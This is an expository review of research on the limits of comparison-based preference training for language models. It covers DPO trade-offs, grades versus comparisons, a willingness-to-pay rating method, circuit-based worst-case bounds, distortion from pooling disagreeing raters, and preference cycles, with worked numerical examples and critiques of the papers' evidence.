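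The proof is sound, but it shows only that every algorithm must sometimes fail, not how often or how badly. There is some evidence that training involves such trade-offs. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 test examples while training a model with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. The average loss fell, but the loss rose on 27 of the examples.

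Developers have more reason to reject independence than any other premise. Blocking a dangerous request in English may be worth little if the model still answers it in French, so the value of one fix can depend on another. The algorithms still fail without the premise, because they would then have to satisfy more kinds of developer. But dropping it weakens any remedy that values each response separately and adds up the values.

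### Whether grades escape the theorem

The theorem covers comparisons, and grades can contain more information than comparisons do. If raters grade relative to the prompt, so that "good" means "good for a poem" or "good for a medical answer", the grades only order the responses to each prompt, and the proof applies unchanged.

Suppose instead that each grade has the same value on every prompt. Grades can then settle some trade-offs that comparisons cannot. Let poor be worth 0, fair t and good 1, with t between 0 and 1. If P's responses to two prompts are good and fair, and Q's are poor and good, each model wins one comparison. But P's total is 1 + t and Q's is 1, so P is better whatever the value of t.

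Other trade-offs remain, such as the one between Steady and Uneven. Suppose two developers agree on the grade of every response, but the first values fair at 0.5 and the second values it at 0.7. An algorithm given only the grades must choose the same model for both, though the first developer should get Uneven and the second Steady. This construction works for any finite list of three or more grades, because we can choose three of them to serve as poor, fair and good.

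It fails with two grades, because there is only one step between them, so the model with more good responses is better. But this assumes that all good responses are equally valuable, which is hardest to believe when there are only two grades.

### Importance and agreement

One reply to the theorem is that real comparisons are noisy and the noise contains information about distances. Skalse and colleagues show that comparisons without errors reveal only order, which isn't enough to choose between actions with random results. Comparisons with errors can reveal relative distances too, if the errors follow the logistic curve exactly and people judge every pair an unlimited number of times.

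Whitfill and Slocum object that the frequency of a choice does not measure its importance, since correcting a spelling mistake and correcting dangerous medical advice can both win nearly every comparison. A developer who can make only one of these corrections cannot use the resulting rewards to choose between them. Most datasets also contain only one comparison per pair, so a network has to estimate the frequencies from similar pairs.

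This objection seems right. Whitfill and Slocum's statistical evidence against the Bradley–Terry model is weaker. When raters put a price on improvements, the distribution of prices was more peaked and had thinner tails than the logistic distribution they say the model implies. But the model describes the noise when people compare the same pair repeatedly, and doesn't restrict how much improvements vary from pair to pair.

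### Willingness to pay

Their remedy is to ask raters for the size of each improvement in money. A rater sees two responses and states the most that he or she would pay to get the better one instead of the worse one. If w is the amount for moving from y to y′, training minimises

$$\big(r(x,y')-r(x,y)-w\big)^2.$$

Five raters, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, made over 25,000 such judgments. Some judgments used the value of a reference improvement as the unit instead of money. The raters reported that stating an amount made each judgment take about 6 to 10 per cent longer. One rater put a value of 6.34 on a proper answer about data structures instead of a spreadsheet error message, and one put 0.13 on a more formal explanation of the term "nuclear family".

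In the first of three tests of the idea, Whitfill and Slocum asked raters to state amounts for three prompts and then say which of two models, differing only on those prompts, they preferred overall. A version of DPO that used the amounts favoured the preferred model in 90.3 per cent of 401 cases, compared with 83.3 per cent for ordinary DPO. This test is the best evidence for the method because it checks the amounts against a choice between whole models. However, the result probably overstates the benefit, because Whitfill and Slocum piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded this one after seeing promising results.

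The second test used a reward model in place of raters and gave the new method the exact differences in reward. The trained model's average reward was 50 per cent higher than with ordinary DPO. This suggests that accurate differences would be valuable, but the test did not show whether people can supply them.

In the third test, they trained a model with 7 billion parameters on the raters' judgments.

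| Measure | Ordinary DPO | DPO with stated amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks the preferred response higher | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighting pairs by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a test of chatbot responses | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The gains were on important pairs and the losses on matters of style, as one would hope. But both methods ranked pairs little better than chance. The results also changed a lot with the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With a weaker penalty, the figures in the first row became 50 and 65 per cent, and with a stronger one they were both 34 per cent. The advantage may be real, but its size is hard to judge from these figures.

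Whitfill and Slocum also report that rewards learned from the amounts had a 56 per cent lower squared error than rewards learned from ordinary comparisons. They measured this error against held-out amounts from the same raters, and only the first method had trained on amounts. Amounts containing only noise would also have given the two methods different errors, contrary to what they say, because training on squared error makes a model's predictions less extreme when labels are noisy, while ordinary DPO isn't trained to match the scale of the amounts. A fairer test would first rescale the ordinary rewards to fit the amounts as well as possible.

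Whitfill and Slocum assume that each extra dollar is worth the same to a rater. This is reasonable for one person and small sums, but a dollar is usually worth less to a rich rater than to a poor one.

Raters didn't actually pay the amounts they gave, but Whitfill and Slocum cite earlier research that found no major difference between real and hypothetical payments. Doubling every amount would do no harm, but if raters exaggerated only for fixes that sound important, such as those to medical answers, they would distort the trade-offs that the amounts are meant to settle.

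Rescaling is a more serious problem because it can change which model scores higher. To make raters comparable, Whitfill and Slocum divide each rater's amounts by that rater's standard deviation. They justify this with the theorem that multiplying all rewards by one number is harmless, but they divide by a different number for each rater, and only one rater judged each pair in the training data. Suppose one rater judges medical answers, with a standard deviation of $10, and another judges poems, with a standard deviation of $1. Model P improves one medical answer by $10, and model Q improves three poems by $1 each. P leads $10 to $3 before rescaling, but Q leads 3 to 1 afterwards.

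Rescaling would be sensible if the raters judged random samples of the same prompts and differed only in how readily they named large amounts. The five raters agreed about 67 per cent of the time on a small shared set of pairs, but that doesn't show whether their amounts were on the same scale.

### How much comparisons can lose

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, calculate how bad the failure can be. They assume the algorithm can request unlimited error-free comparisons at any time. They treat a language model as a set of *circuits*, or ways of answering, learned in its initial training. Later training only changes which circuit handles which prompt. There are many more prompts than circuits, and the model can't distinguish every prompt, so it has to treat whole groups of prompts alike.

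The following values fit one of their examples, in which a model must use the same circuit for three prompts.

| Circuit | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

C is the best choice, but it never ranks first on any prompt. Across the three prompts, A wins four comparisons, C wins three and B wins two, and standard training on comparisons favours the circuit with the most wins. Another algorithm might choose C, but it couldn't tell from the comparisons alone whether C was best, because if C's values were all 0.3, every comparison would come out the same and A would be best.

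Zhao and colleagues prove that for any starting model and any algorithm, there are values for which the best available model is better than the trained one by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of circuits. Noise in people's choices doesn't always help. If people choose a response worth u over one worth v with probability u/(u + v), only the ratio matters, so halving both values on one prompt halves its importance without changing how often people choose either response. A few numerical judgments can help a lot, though. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting rule that keeps the loss within a fixed factor, using a number of such judgments that grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of circuits.

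These are worst cases, and the circuit picture is simplified. A model that could choose separately for every prompt would need only the order, so the theorem matters to the extent that real models have to compromise between prompts. Zhao and colleagues suggest that *backtracking*, in which a model stops to check and correct its reasoning, is like circuit C because it helps on hard problems but looks wasteful on problems the model would have solved anyway.

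They had Gemini 2.0 Pro compare pairs of correct answers to 50 reasoning questions, and in a substantial majority of cases it preferred the answer without backtracking. This supports one step of the argument. But the rater was a language model, it is reasonable to prefer the shorter of two correct answers, and they didn't test what training on these preferences would do.

### Pooling people who disagree

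These arguments would hold even if all the comparisons came from one person, and pooling different people's comparisons can lose more information. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) assumes that each person follows a Bradley–Terry model with their own values between 0 and 1. Suppose a person chooses A over B with probability σ(5d), where d is A's lead in value for that person. If 70 per cent of people prefer A by 0.3 and 30 per cent prefer B by 1, B's average value is higher by 0.09. But A wins 57 per cent of the comparisons, so a pooled Bradley–Terry model gives A the higher reward. Because the probability of choosing a response can't exceed 1, strong preferences count for less in the pooled comparisons than in the average value.

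Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person makes one comparison and choices are as noisy as in this example, no method can guarantee more than about 40 per cent of the best possible average value. *Nash learning from human feedback*, which looks for a mix of responses that no other mix beats in head-to-head comparisons, achieves nearly the best possible guarantee. The guarantee for standard reward-model training can be much worse, especially when training penalizes moving away from the starting model.

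Pooled comparisons may not even produce an order. Suppose one rater ranks three responses J, K, L from best to worst, a second ranks them K, L, J, and a third ranks them L, J, K. Each rater is consistent, but J beats K, K beats L and L beats J, each by two votes to one. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use the same win rates to show that no reward can fit such a cycle. Each win rate of 2/3 requires a lead of log 2, or about 0.69, so the three leads should add up to 2.08. But

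$$\big(r(J)-r(K)\big)+\big(r(K)-r(L)\big)+\big(r(L)-r(J)\big)=0$$

for any rewards. The best fit gives all three responses the same reward and predicts that every comparison is a toss-up.

Dong and colleagues also consider how a network represents the responses. A representation that doesn't distinguish J from L removes the cycle, but it also loses the information that most raters prefer L to J. They prove that a reward model's avoidable loss is the sum of two parts, one from merging responses that people judge differently and one from disagreements that no reward can fit. A richer representation reduces the first part but can increase the second. In their tests on preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot responses, the total was often lowest for a representation of intermediate size.

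They conclude that the richest representation may not be the best, but the theory gives no reason to expect this. If a richer representation keeps every distinction that a coarser one makes, a reward model can ignore the new distinctions and do at least as well. Where the total loss rose, the fitting procedure probably failed to find the best reward. The cycles are still a real problem, because a reward could not fit them even with more data or a larger network.

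Average grades cannot form a cycle, because each response gets one number and numbers have an order. If the three raters used poor, fair and good for their rankings, each response would get one of each grade, and the three responses would tie no matter how the grades were spaced. If they graded from 1 to 5 instead, whether the tie broke would depend on how each rater used the scale.

| | J | K | L |
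|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Rater 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Rater 3 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Average | 3.00 | 2.67 | 3.33 |

L wins because it is the favourite of rater 3, who uses the whole scale. This is the right result if rater 3 sees larger differences between the responses than the others do, but not if rater 3 just gives extreme grades more readily. L would win however the five grades were spaced. If rater 3 had given J a 4, J and L would tie if the grades were evenly spaced, and L would win only if the step from 4 to 5 were larger than the step from 3 to 4.
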